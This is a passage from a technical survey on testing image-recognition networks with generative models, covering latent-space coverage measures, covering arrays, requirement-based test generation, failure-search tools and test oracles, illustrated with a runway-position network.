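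*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes consistency across training runs, which makes a tester's coverage score repeatable, from alignment with the true factors, which gives the cells a meaning. For alignment, the paper recommends applying independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes, after training. That method needs data that are not normally distributed, but the runway's two-stage VAE is built to make its latent codes normal. The closer the codes are to normal, the better the prior predicts the probability of each cell, but the less information remains for finding the right axes.

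### Does coverage need named axes?

Dola and colleagues reply that Input Distribution Coverage doesn't depend on a mapping from features to axes. Its cells tile the whole latent space, including any subspace in which a feature varies, so covering combinations of cells also covers the features.

The argument is sound for a suite that hits every cell, because small cells fill the space however they are rotated. It fails for suites that cover combinations of only two or three axes. The four points (−1, 1), (−0.3, 0.3), (0.3, −0.3) and (1, −1) hit all eight axis-interval pairs from the rotation example, yet the coordinates of each point add up to zero. If heading depended on that sum, every test would show the aircraft at the same angle. With three axes, a suite can cover every pair of intervals and still have this problem, because the tester can choose the third coordinate to cancel the other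 two.

Few real suites are so contrived, and a large random suite spreads out in every direction. Dola and colleagues also report that their measure worked across three kinds of VAE. Unnamed axes are therefore good enough for detecting that a suite lacks variety, since a thousand near-copies of one runway fall into few intervals however the axes are oriented. They also suffice for generating varied tests and for calculating a cell's probability under the prior, which depends only on the cell's boundaries.

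Regions without a meaning are not good enough for ranking small test suites. The points (±1, ±1) hit four pairs of axis and interval, and the points (0, ±1.41), (±1.41, 0) hit six, but turning the axes by 45 degrees swaps the two scores. An engineer also cannot compare coverage percentages from two separately trained generators, find out which weather a suite lacks, or argue from the score that the tests covered a safety requirement.

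### Defining the classes in words

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirements instead. Each requirement has the form "if *precondition*, then the network shall *postcondition*" and is built from a fixed glossary of terms. The precondition defines the test class, and the postcondition is the oracle, the rule for deciding whether the network's output is right.

The method has these steps:

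1. Label every training image with glossary terms. For digits, a program measures thickness, slant and height. For driving scenes, a program reads the terms off a graph of the cars, lanes and signals in the image. For faces and animals, a model that answers questions about pictures does the labelling.
2. Keep the images that satisfy one precondition, and use them to fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model with 12 billion parameters. The fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.
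3. Prompt the fine-tuned model with the precondition, feed the images to the network under test, and check each output against the postcondition.

The team wrote 23 requirements for four datasets.

| Dataset | Requirements | Example precondition | Example postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | The digit is a 7 and is very thick | Label as 7 |
| Faces | 6 | The person is wearing eyeglasses and a hat | Label as eyeglasses |
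| Simulated driving | 7 | A vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane | Do not accelerate |
| ImageNet animals | 4 | The single real animal has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs | Label as some kind of bird |

Without fine-tuning, Flux generated some cars driving the wrong way and changed the camera height. Fine-tuning brought the digits and driving scenes much closer to the training images, but it made little difference for faces, probably because Flux had already been trained on many faces.

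To measure how well the generated images matched their descriptions, the researchers trained a classifier for each glossary term. Across the 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the images matched. The average was 95.2% for faces and 82.3% for driving, where single requirements ranged from 65% to 97%. The classifiers also make mistakes. They accepted 94.8% of real driving images that met a precondition but only 85.2% of real face images that did, partly because people had mislabelled some of the faces. The 82.3% for driving is therefore somewhat too low, and the 95.2% for faces is hard to interpret.

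Mozumder and colleagues then ran 1,000 tests per requirement, ten times, and found failures for 17 of the 19. To see how many were genuine, they inspected 30 failing images in each of the ten cases where fewer than 90% of tests had passed. They report false-positive rates below 11.5%. But they calculate that rate as a share of all tests, including those that passed, so it understates how many of the failures were false. For the requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is close ahead, none of the 30 failing images met the precondition. Each showed a car within 10 metres, so not accelerating was correct. About 11.3% of the tests for this requirement failed, apparently all of them falsely, and the reported false-positive rate is therefore 11.3%.

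The cause was the fine-tuning data, which included cars 16 to 25 metres ahead. The model had not learned the distance precisely. When the researchers removed those images and fine-tuned again, one of 1,000 tests failed, and that test also broke the precondition.

Some of the genuine failures revealed a vague requirement. The driving network often did not slow down for a red light, but the light was far away in the failing images, so the researchers suggest adding a distance to the precondition. On ImageNet, three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of tests. When all three misclassified an insect, they often gave the label of a flower, as with a moth sitting on a daisy. An engineer has to decide whether that counts as a fault, and the description makes that decision possible.

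### Words and axes for the runway

Classes defined by text lack some properties of cells. They overlap, since a car can face a red light while driving in the rightmost lane, and a list of requirements does not cover most situations. No formula gives their probabilities. Checking a postcondition is also a weaker test than comparing the output with a measured answer. For example, "If the aircraft is more than two metres left of the centreline, the network shall report a position to the left" checks the direction of the estimate but not its size.

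Rare conditions are the hardest to fine-tune for. Several of the filtered training sets in the RBT4DNN study held fewer than 300 images, and if the simulator never produced images of a worn centre line, there is nothing to fine-tune on. Computing time is less of a problem. Fine-tuning for one driving requirement took 82.5 minutes on average on a single graphics processor, so 20 runway conditions would take a little over a day at that rate.

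The two approaches can be combined. Mozumder and colleagues suggest covering the latent space systematically within each precondition, as evidence that testing was thorough when it finds no faults. For the small runway network, a VAE that takes offset and heading as inputs could also take the simulator's cloud setting, and these inputs would define the named classes. The remaining latent axes need no names, because they only vary the tests within a class such as "two to three metres left, overcast".

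## Drawing the regions and measuring coverage

Whether or not the latent axes have names, the tester has to decide where to divide each one into intervals and which combinations of intervals a test suite must reach. Coverage is the share of those combinations that the suite reaches.

### The first proposal

Byun and Rayadurgam cut every axis into intervals of equal probability and required at least one test in every cell. With k axes and m intervals per axis, their measure is:

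$$\text{cell coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cells that contain at least one test}}{m^k}$$

The experiment used handwritten digits and a VAE with eight axes and three intervals per axis, which makes 3^8 = 6,561 cells. The test images came from EMNIST, which has 28,000 images of each digit. The images of any single digit covered between 14% and 30% of the cells, and all ten digits together covered 83.6%. For comparison, neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold, was 73.3% or 73.4% for every single digit and 73.5% for all ten, so it couldn't be used to tell a suite containing only 1s from a varied suite.

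They also measured how strongly the cells or neurons that an image covers are associated with the digit it shows, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). It was 0.83 for the latent cells, 0.13 for neuron coverage, and 0.42 for a third measure, which counts neurons whose activations fall outside their training range. With so many cells, chance alone would give the latent measure about 0.14 on 280,000 images, far below 0.83.

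The experiment shows that latent cells sort digits well, but Byun and Rayadurgam didn't test whether a suite with higher coverage finds more errors, and they call their choice of eight axes and three intervals arbitrary. The ten single-digit scores add up to 214.6%, which is 2.6 times the score for all digits together, so the cells that the images reached hold 2.6 different digits on average. Many of these digits may be in a cell only because of a few stray images, but one test can't represent a cell whose images have different correct labels.

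### Input Distribution Coverage, step by step

Dola and colleagues kept the equal-probability intervals but changed most of the rest of the method, partly because it could produce too many cells. One of their VAEs has 63 informative axes, and 20 intervals on each would make more than 10^81 cells.

1. *Filter the images.* An out-of-distribution detector removes images that are too unlike the training data.
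2. *Encode the rest.* The mean of the encoder's distribution gives each image a position.
3. *Drop uninformative axes.* An axis goes if its average divergence from the prior is below 0.01.
4. *Check the shell.* Images whose distance from the origin lies outside the chosen shell don't count.
5. *Cut the axes.* With Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, interval j of m runs from Φ⁻¹((j−1)/m) to Φ⁻¹(j/m).
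6. *Collect the tuples.* A t-way tuple is a choice of t axes with one interval on each. The method lists every tuple that at least one image hits.
7. *Divide by the number of feasible tuples.* A tuple is feasible if some point in the shell has coordinates in all of its intervals.

$$\text{t-way coverage} = \frac{\text{feasible t-way tuples hit by at least one image}}{\text{all feasible t-way tuples}}$$

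Their worked example uses four images to test a network trained on the simple shapes of dSprites. The filter rejects one, which is entirely black. The other three are mapped to a latent space with five informative axes and four intervals per axis, which gives 20 one-way tuples. The three images cover 11 of these, so coverage is 55%. Two more images, decoded from suitably chosen intervals, cover the remaining nine.

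The 0.01 cut-off for uninformative axes came from inspecting the gaps between the divergence values of several VAEs. In a VAE for clothing images, one axis was just above the cut-off. The encoded images bunched in the middle of that axis and left nine of its 20 intervals empty, so no suite of ordinary clothing images could have reached full coverage. An engineer with a low coverage score should look for such an axis before collecting more images.

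### Why noise lands in a cell too

An encoder turns any 512 pixel values into a mean and a spread on each axis, and it cannot reject an image. The intervals cover each axis from minus infinity to plus infinity, so every image falls into exactly one cell. An image of random noise therefore raises the coverage score as much as a new view of the runway does. The shell check catches the noise image only if its means lie unusually near the origin or far from it, which is not guaranteed.

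Dola and colleagues filter out images that don't belong, mainly with a score called likelihood regret. To compute it, they train the VAE's encoder further on a single image and measure how much this raises the probability that the VAE gives the image. The probability rises little for a familiar image, because the encoder already handles it well. To set the threshold, the tester collects images that don't belong and picks the value that best separates them from those that do. For dSprites, the images that didn't belong were digits, clothing, Japanese characters, blank images and noise, and the best threshold was 40.3.

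It isn't clear how reliable the filter is. Dola and colleagues ran three filters on 2,000 altered CIFAR-10 images from two test generators.

| Filter | Images accepted | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | 1,686 | 1.17 |
| Input complexity | 1,845 | 0.19 |
| ODIN | 1,628 | 0.09 |

The strictest and most lenient filters disagree on at least 217 images, about 11% of the suite. The results give the number of images each filter accepted but not how many of those belonged, so they don't show which filter is best. The calibration is also easy, since separating dSprites shapes from photographs of shoes doesn't test a threshold on near misses, such as pictures of a different runway.

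The filter can also reject valid images. When a test generator brightened images of digits and clothing, the filter rejected the vast majority, although some may still have been readable. It could likewise reject runway images with strong glare, which the wing camera will certainly capture. The coverage score ignores rejected images, so the engineer should keep and inspect them.

ODIN can't be used with the runway network f because it relies on a classifier's class probabilities, and f outputs two numbers. Likelihood regret would work but is slow. It would take around three hours on the 13,502 runway test images at the speed Dola and colleagues measured on digits, about 0.8 seconds per image. With most of their VAEs, they could encode 10,000 images and count their tuples in seconds.

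### Counting tuples for the runway

The runway example has eight axes with 20 intervals each, which gives 25.6 billion cells, too many for any practical suite to reach. Combinations of fewer axes are much easier to cover. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight axes and 20^3 = 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, which gives 448,000 three-way tuples. Each image has one position on every axis, so it covers exactly one tuple for each choice of axes, or 56 in all. Full three-way coverage therefore requires at least 8,000 tests.

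| Axes combined | Tuples | Tuples hit by one test | Fewest tests for full coverage | Expected coverage of 10,000 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 8 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 11,200 | 28 | 400 | 100% |
| 3 | 448,000 | 56 | 8,000 | 71% |
| 4 | 11.2 million | 70 | 160,000 | 6% |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 1 | 25.6 billion | 0.00004% |

The last row ignores the cells that miss the shell.

Removing infeasible combinations does not change the three-way count. A three-way tuple leaves five axes free, so a point with three coordinates close to zero can still reach the shell by moving along a fourth. The outermost intervals begin at 1.645, and a point with that value on three axes and zero on the rest is only 2.85 from the origin, well inside the outer radius. The outer radius would rule out a three-way tuple only if the tester used more than 2,000 intervals per axis. The feasibility check matters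 when the tester requires whole cells, as Byun and Rayadurgam did, but the tester can skip it for most three-way scores.

The last column of the table gives the engineer a benchmark. Under the prior, all 8,000 combinations on three given axes are equally likely, so n independent draws reach an expected share of:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8000}\right)^n$$

For 13,502 images this is 81.5%. If the runway test set scores 50%, its images are much less varied than the same number of random draws from the prior. Two likely causes would be near-identical frames from the same taxi run and a mismatch between the encoded data and the prior.

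Without such a benchmark, the percentage means little. Dola and colleagues chose three-way tuples because two-way coverage saturated too early in their trials. They chose 20 intervals because that kept every test set in their study at or below 80%, which left room to compare suites. The score also depends on the VAE. Given the same random samples of test images, two-stage VAEs produced the highest coverage on all three datasets compared, and β-TCVAEs were among the lowest. The orientation of the axes can also change the score. A target such as "90% coverage" therefore has to specify the generator, the number of intervals and the number of axes combined in each tuple.

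### Other ways to draw the regions

The intervals can also follow the data instead of the prior. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, place the boundaries so that each interval holds an equal share of the encoded training images. This corrects a mismatch on a single axis, such as the clothing axis with nine empty intervals, but not holes that appear only when two or more axes are combined.

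Another option is to cluster the encoded images and treat each cluster as a region. Clusters avoid prior holes because they form only where there are data. But a test suite can cover every cluster and still contain only one image from a very large one. Clustering also works poorly for the runway images, because position and heading vary continuously and the second stage of a two-stage VAE learns to map the encoded data to a single bell-shaped distribution, which leaves few gaps between groups. The codes of a VQ-VAE already act as clusters, but a single code can also cover a large and varied share of the images.

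*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that clusters only the failures. The method trains a VAE that takes the class as an input, searches its latent space for points whose images the network gets wrong, and groups those points. On digits and traffic signs it found failures for every class, with up to 75 times the yield of random latent sampling. It also detected faults that the researchers had built into a network to test it.

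A cluster of failures is more useful to a developer than a coverage gap because it shows which images to examine. It can't replace coverage, because there is no total number of clusters to divide by. If the search finds no clusters, either the network is good or the search is weak. An engineer could use intervals to find where a suite has few tests and failure clusters to find where f needs work.

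### Does coverage track variety?

The best evidence that coverage reflects the variety of features in a test suite comes from dSprites, a dataset where the true features of every image are known. Dola and colleagues started with suites whose images showed only some values of a feature. They then added either images with a new value or about nine times as many images as the suite already had, all with the old values. With two of the six sizes, the median three-way coverage was 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, but adding 221,000 images of the same two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. New values raised coverage more in 585 of 750 such comparisons.

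Rotation was the exception, as new values didn't help more than extra images. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so images at many of the new angles weren't new. This counts in favour of the measure, which depends on what the images show and not on their labels in the dataset.

A test on real digits gives weaker evidence. Dola and colleagues split the MNIST test set into left-leaning and right-leaning digits. Coverage was 59.3% for the full set and 36.3% and 32.8% for the two parts, while a score based on deliberately altered networks hardly changed. But smaller suites have lower coverage whatever their slant. If all tuples were equally easy to reach, a random half of a suite with 59.3% coverage would cover about 36%. Assuming the two parts were about equal in size, most of the drop may be due to suite size.

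### Does coverage track faults?

Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between three-way coverage and the number of misclassified images. They built a series of 20 suites for each latent axis. The first suite held the test images in the first interval, and each later suite added the images from the next interval to the previous suite, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall along the series. Almost any quantity that grows with the suite, including the number of images, would have correlated as strongly, so the result is not evidence that coverage predicts faults better than size does.

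*TEASMA*, an independent study, defines a fault better. Because a hundred misclassified images may share one cause, it groups the misclassified training images by their visual features and counts each group as one fault. A suite detects a fault if it contains at least one image from the group. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the study drew many random subsets of different sizes, and coverage again had a rank correlation of 0.99 or 1 with the share of faults detected. Subset size varied here too, so this correlation has the same problem.

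Their second test is more informative. For each network, they used the training images to fit a curve that predicts the share of faults detected based on the coverage score, then applied it to subsets of the test images. The typical error was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions based on mutation score, which measures how well a suite exposes deliberately altered copies of the network, had an error of 0.09, but mutation analysis took about eight times as long to run.

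The suites also usually found more faults than the coverage curve predicted. When the researchers plotted the real detection rate against the prediction, the slope was between 1.10 and 1.62 for every network. Underestimating is the safer kind of error, but it comes from a basic limit of the method, which computes latent coverage without running f. An image that f handles easily therefore raises the score as much as one it gets wrong, and a suite has the same coverage whether the network is good or bad.

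To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size, a study has to compare suites of equal size. Byun and colleagues come closest to doing this. They went through a large pool of images in random order, kept each image that raised coverage, and stopped at a fixed limit. Their VAE had seven axes with five or six intervals each. They compared the selected images with a random selection and with the images the network was most uncertain about. The table gives the share of selected images that the network got wrong, as a range over three networks. The coverage column uses six intervals per axis.

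| Task | Random | Latent coverage | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11.0–11.5% | 7.1–7.7% | 31.0–41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11% | 11.2–11.6% | 24.5–43.3% |
| Driving | 16.0–17.4% | 40.0–65.0% | 55.7–78.3% |

Selecting for latent coverage found fewer failures than random selection on digits, about the same number on CIFAR-10, and more than twice as many on driving images. Unlike the other pools, the driving pool came from a separate recording, made under different conditions from the training data. Selecting for coverage favours images in sparsely filled cells, and the difficult images in a shifted recording may well fall there. But Byun and colleagues didn't use an out-of-distribution filter. The filter in Input Distribution Coverage might have rejected some of the images that produced the gain, so the driving result may not carry over to the filtered method.

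Ranking by uncertainty found more failures than coverage on all nine networks, and adding a coverage requirement usually made it worse. But it needs a pool with more images than the tester can label, and it doesn't measure how complete a suite is. Coverage did better at producing balanced suites. In the driving task, the steering angles in suites chosen by coverage matched the training distribution more closely (about 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match) than those in random suites (about 0.64).

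Low coverage gives the runway engineer a good reason to collect more varied images, but high coverage is weak evidence that the test suite would have exposed f's errors.

### Does the network treat a region alike?

High coverage would be stronger evidence if f gave the same verdict throughout each region, but this is unlikely with three-way tuples. A tuple fixes the intervals on three axes and leaves the other five free, so it contains 20^5 = 3.2 million cells, and each test checks only one of them. Testers accept this for ordinary software because most faults there depend on only a few settings at once. Nobody has shown that the same holds for latent axes, and a failure that depends on a mixture of many axes would not fit this pattern.

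Whole cells are more plausible regions, but they differ greatly in width. With 20 equally likely intervals, the two next to zero are each 0.126 wide, while the outermost two have no outer limit. If one axis tracked the aircraft's sideways offset at two metres per latent unit, the intervals next to the centreline would each cover 25 centimetres, and the outermost interval on each side would cover everything beyond 3.3 metres. The regions are coarsest in the tails, where images are rare and a network has seen the fewest examples.

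An engineer can test for uniformity directly by sampling pairs:

1. Draw a latent point from the prior and note which interval it falls into on each axis.
2. Draw a second point from the same cell. On an axis where the first point is in interval j, pick a random number between (j−1)/20 and j/20 and apply Φ⁻¹.
3. Decode both points, run f on both images, and record whether each one passes.
4. Repeat for a thousand pairs or more, and count the mixed pairs, in which one image passes and the other fails.

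If f fails on a share p of all images, two unrelated images form a mixed pair with probability 2p(1−p). Dividing the observed rate by this gives a measure of how little the regions tell the tester:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of mixed pairs within cells}}{2p(1-p)}$$

H is 0 if every cell passes or fails as a whole, and 1 if two images from the same cell are no more likely to get the same verdict than two unrelated images. With a failure rate of 5%, 9.5% of unrelated pairs are mixed, meaning one image passes and the other fails. If 10 of 1,000 pairs from the same cell are mixed, H is about 0.1 and one test represents its cell fairly well. If 80 are mixed, H is about 0.84 and the cells are nearly useless as test classes. When failures are very rare, mixed pairs are too, and the engineer can compare the size of f's error on the two images instead.

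The same test works for three-way tuples. The second point stays in the same intervals as the first on three chosen axes and is redrawn from the prior on the other five. If H is low for cells and close to 1 for tuples, a suite with full three-way coverage has sampled the latent space widely but has not checked each tuple it reached.

Finer intervals would lower H, but halving all of them would raise the smallest possible three-way suite from 8,000 tests to 64,000. Sorting the mixed pairs by axis and interval first, then splitting only the intervals where they are common, would add fewer tests. In the runway model, those may well be the outermost intervals.

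## Generating tests in each region and judging the network's output

A coverage score shows which combinations of intervals a test suite misses. The tester can fill those gaps by picking a point in each missing combination, decoding it with the generator and running f on the resulting image. This requires a manageable number of points that together reach every combination. The tester also has to decide whether f's answer for each image is right, although a generated runway image has no measured heading to compare it with.

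### A suite that reaches every combination

CIT4DNN chooses its points with a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per latent axis, where each entry is an interval on that axis. In an array of strength t, every combination of intervals from any t columns appears in at least one row. For example, three axes that are each split into a low and a high half form eight cells, but four rows are enough to cover every pair of halves from any two axes: low-low-low, low-high-high, high-low-high and high-high-low.

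Dola and colleagues add the condition that each row must be able to reach the shell. The algorithm has these steps:

1. *Cut the axes.* Divide each axis into intervals of equal probability, 20 in most of the experiments.
2. *Compute the radii.* Convert the chosen probability band into an inner and an outer distance from the origin.
3. *Build the array.* Add rows one at a time until the array covers every feasible combination, and accept only rows whose cell overlaps the shell.
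4. *Permute the columns.* Reorder the array's columns at random.
5. *Draw a point for each row.* On each axis, sample the normal distribution within the row's interval.
6. *Repair the misses.* If the point lies outside the shell, ask a constraint solver for a point that lies in both the cell and the shell.
7. *Decode.* Turn each point into an image with the generator.

A tester can repeat steps 4 to 7 to get more tests from the same array. The array depends only on the number of axes, the number of intervals, the strength and the band, so the tester can build it once and reuse it for every generator with eight axes.

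For the runway, with strength 3 and the central 99% of the mass, CIT4DNN produced 13,504 tests in 13 seconds. Random sampling needed 97,100 images and 124 seconds to cover the same combinations. In the far tail, between the central 99.99% and 99.9999%, CIT4DNN covered every combination in 64 seconds, while an hour of random sampling covered 85% of them.

### One row, from intervals to an image

Dola and colleagues illustrate the method with two latent axes and four intervals per axis. The boundaries of intervals 1 to 4, in order, are −3.25, −0.67, 0, 0.67 and 3.25. The band lies between the central 97% and the central 99% of the mass, and the example uses only its outer shell, at distances of 2.898 to 3.255 from the origin. The four cells around the origin contain no points that far out.

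With strength 1, every interval must appear at least once on each axis. The example array has six rows: (1,1), (2,4), (3,1), (1,2), (4,3) and (4,4). The paper says that six are required, but the four rows (2,4), (3,1), (1,2) and (4,3) already contain every interval on both axes, so an array built this way can be longer than necessary.

Row (2,4) asks for a first coordinate between −0.674 and 0 and a second between 0.674 and 3.255. A draw might give (−0.4, 1.3), which is only 1.36 from the origin. About 0.6% of draws from this cell land in the shell, so redrawing until one succeeds would be slow. The algorithm instead passes the problem to the solver in terms of the squared coordinates, v₁ and v₂:

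$$0 < v_1 \le 0.674^2, \qquad 0.674^2 \le v_2 \le 3.255^2, \qquad 2.898^2 \le v_1 + v_2 \le 3.255^2$$

The squared distance from the origin is linear in the squared coordinates v₁ and v₂, which makes the conditions easy to solve. The solver returns v₁ = 0.04 and v₂ = 9. Taking square roots and restoring the signs gives the point (−0.2, 3), at distance 3.007, which the generator decodes into an image. Elsewhere the paper gives this point as (−0.3, 3.0), which also meets the conditions. Swapping the columns changes the row to (4,2) and the repaired point to (3, −0.2), which decodes to a different image.

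Permuting the array's columns yields many new tests. One row for handwritten digits has nine entries, one per axis, and two of them are the same interval. The paper counts 362,879 distinct reorderings of that row, but swapping the two equal entries changes nothing, so the correct number is half of 9!, or 181,440.

The repair step can produce the same test repeatedly, because the conditions above include the cell's boundaries and the radii but not the original draw. If the solver always returns the same solution to the same problem, every draw from this cell that misses the shell ends up at the same point. The solver is rarely needed near the centre of the mass, but it supplies most of the points in the far tail. The tests there still cover the combinations, but they are not a random sample of the band.

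### Faults by probability band

Dola and colleagues ran CIT4DNN on five datasets and five bands. For each combination of dataset and band, they reported the numbers of faults and tests, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Central 99% | 49% to 99% | 94% to 99% | 99% to 99.99% | 99.99% to 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 768 of 14,658 | 795 of 14,668 | 1,266 of 15,421 | 1,792 of 15,825 | 3,145 of 16,073 |
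| Clothing | 4,341 of 17,777 | 4,324 of 17,791 | 4,575 of 18,037 | 4,659 of 18,227 | 4,953 of 18,366 |
| House numbers | 5,537 of 29,702 | 5,519 of 29,698 | 5,998 of 29,703 | 6,492 of 29,711 | 7,320 of 29,717 |
| Runway | 1,739 of 13,504 | 1,720 of 13,534 | 2,254 of 14,660 | 2,480 of 15,171 | 2,626 of 15,446 |
| Driving simulator | 1,567 of 26,028 | 1,565 of 26,014 | 1,560 of 26,025 | 1,503 of 26,056 | 1,559 of 26,071 |

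The failure rate is higher in the far tail than in the centre on every dataset except the driving simulator, and it rises gradually through the bands in between.

A "fault" in this table is a disagreement between two networks trained for the same task. Two classifiers disagree when they choose different classes. At least one of them must then be wrong, so they can't disagree on real images more often than their two error rates added together. The two digit networks have test accuracies of 99.05% and 98.53%, so they can disagree on at most 2.4% of the real test images. They disagreed on 5.2% of the generated digits from the central 99%. For clothing, the limit is 14.2% and the networks disagreed on 24.4% of the generated images. For house numbers, the limit is 8.3% and they disagreed on 18.6%.

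Something about the generated images therefore makes the networks disagree much more than they do on real images. The generated images may be clear but harder to classify, or they may show no definite digit or garment. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

For the runway, a test fails only if the two heading estimates have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the range of headings in the test data. If headings ranged over 60 degrees, the threshold would be 3 degrees. Estimates of −1 and 2.5 degrees would count as a fault, while 2 and 20 degrees would pass. The cross-track estimates are not compared, so f's estimate of the aircraft's position could be wrong by several metres without a test failing. Dola and colleagues also built the second network by adding two layers to f and trained both in the same way, which makes shared errors more likely.

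### Searching for failures

A tester who mainly wants failures can use the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) starts at a random latent point and adds a random number to one coordinate. It decodes the new point, scores the image, keeps the change if the score improves, and moves on to the next coordinate. The score can measure how unusual the network's internal activations are, and a variant searches for images on which two networks differ. The same search on raw pixels reached a similar score with an image that looked like static, whereas the latent search produced an image that resembled a digit.

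LATTE, the tool in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, uses a VQ-VAE to encode a real image, called the seed, and an image of another class, called the anchor. It then moves three tenths of the way from the encoded seed to the encoded anchor, replaces the result with the nearest codes and decodes it. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one test, so the results of one test don't guide the next.

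The LATTE experiments compared the three tools on 10,000 tests each, counting disagreements between two networks.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Clothing | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| House numbers | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

LATTE found about two to four times as many disagreements as CIT4DNN, but SINVAD found far fewer, so steering towards failures doesn't always find more of them than systematic sampling. When Dola and colleagues let SINVAD run for five hours on digits, it found 842 faults, compared with 671 from one pass of CIT4DNN. A second pass with permuted columns raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339, and the two passes took 50 seconds in total.

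It is also unclear which CIT4DNN band LATTE was compared with. The CIT4DNN figures reported for clothing and house numbers almost exactly match the far-tail rates in the table of bands. On digits, however, the far-tail rate would give about 1,960 faults in 10,000 tests instead of 718, and LATTE's lead would be much smaller.

LATTE's advantage also depends on how far it moves from the seed. The researchers used an image-recognition network's features to measure how much each test differed from its seed. On digits, this difference was about 0.11 at three steps and 0.29 at five, while the number of failures levelled off after three or four steps. A 4 that moves towards a 9 will eventually become a 9, and the researchers did not inspect the images to see where this happens.

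HyNeA, the diffusion-based tool from Weissl and colleagues, made its target fail in every search. The targets were three ImageNet classifiers, a face-attribute classifier and an object detector for driving. Since every search succeeded, the failure rate doesn't show how good a network is. The number of evaluations per search might, since one ImageNet classifier took about 17 on average and the other two about 25, but the spread for each was as large as the average.

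Passes are informative in systematic sampling, whereas a guided search may never have visited the regions where it found no failures. In the runway suite of 13,504 tests, each of the 160 single intervals receives about 675 tests, each pair of intervals about 34, and each triple fewer than two. With this many tests per interval, an engineer can see that failures cluster at one end of an axis and are absent at the other, but a pass in a single triple is still almost no evidence.

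The engineer can combine the two approaches by running the covering array first and then searching from the points where f failed, which shows how far each problem extends. Searches can also reveal which classes a network confuses. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up some training labels, and their search detected the effect on the network sooner than the standard test data did.

### Where the verdict comes from

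Testers use four kinds of oracle for generated images, and each makes errors of its own.

| Oracle | Failure | Cause of a false alarm | Cause of a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label given to the generator | f's answer differs from the label | The generator drew something else | f's answer matches a wrong label |
| Second network | The two answers differ enough | The image is unclear, or only the second network is wrong | Both networks make the same mistake |
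| Bound on the output | f's answer breaks a rule | The image breaks the rule's assumptions | A wrong answer stays within the bound |
| Human check | A person disagrees with f | The person misreads the image | The person can't judge the quantity |

Byun and Rayadurgam tested a handwritten digit classifier that was 99.15% accurate on real validation images. To generate the tests, they trained a two-stage VAE that takes the digit's class as an extra input. A request for a 7 should produce a 7, so the requested class is the expected answer. The VAE generated 300,256 tests in about six minutes, and the classifier appeared to fail 1,000 of them. The researchers reviewed those 1,000 images in 28 minutes and accepted 663 as genuine failures. The rest were too confusing even for a person or had the wrong label.

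The apparent failure rate was 0.33%, which fell to 0.22% after inspection. The classifier failed on 0.85% of the real validation images, so the generated digits were easier to classify than real ones. The inspection covered only failed tests. If the generator drew a 9 when asked for a 4 and the classifier answered 4, the test passed and nobody checked the image.

To catch errors of 2 degrees in f, the runway engineer needs a generator whose images match the requested heading to well within 2 degrees. The engineer can check this without using any network by fitting a line to the centreline in a sample of generated images and calculating the heading from the line's position and slope.

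Comparing f with a second network is popular because it requires no labels, but it can miss many of f's mistakes. If f is wrong on 100 images and the second network makes the same mistake on 60 of them, the comparison reveals only the other 40. A network with a different architecture and different training images would share fewer mistakes with f than the related network used for the runway.

Bounds catch fewer errors but rarely raise false alarms. If no image in the data shows an offset beyond 10 metres, an estimate of 14 metres must be wrong. RBT4DNN attaches bounds of this kind to its text descriptions. If the generator takes heading and offset as inputs, the engineer can set a tighter bound by keeping both fixed, changing only the other latent coordinates, and requiring f's two estimates to stay nearly the same. This test would catch a network whose estimates shift when clouds appear,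 but would miss one whose heading estimate is always 3 degrees too far left.

People are good at judging whether a picture shows a runway, but they struggle to read a heading to the nearest degree from 16 by 32 grey pixels. For this application, people should judge whether an image is valid, and another oracle should supply the correct answer. At 1.7 seconds per image, a person would need about 50 minutes to check the 1,739 faults from the central 99%, and more than six hours to check all 13,504 tests.

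### How many of the images are valid

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, three older tools that alter the pixels of existing images. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. The invalid tests also made test suites look more thorough. The first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 69.2% of the neurons in a small digit-recognition network, and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%.

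That study used a VAE to judge validity and counted an image as invalid if the VAE gave it a low probability, with the threshold set in much the same way as in Input Distribution Coverage. This is reasonable for pixel-level tools, but it would be circular for latent-space tests, because a VAE tends to give high probabilities to images from its own decoder. People have to judge the validity of those tests. In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, the share of failures that were valid ranged from 23% to 100%.

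Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, collected 18,000 ratings of 800 images from more than 500 people. Raters saw two classes more often in the images that SINVAD had optimised to confuse a classifier than in images from other methods, and they took longer to answer. As Kang and colleagues argue, this is evidence that the latent space matches human perception. But an image that people read as either a 4 or a 9 has no right answer, so a classifier that picks one of the two hasn't failed.

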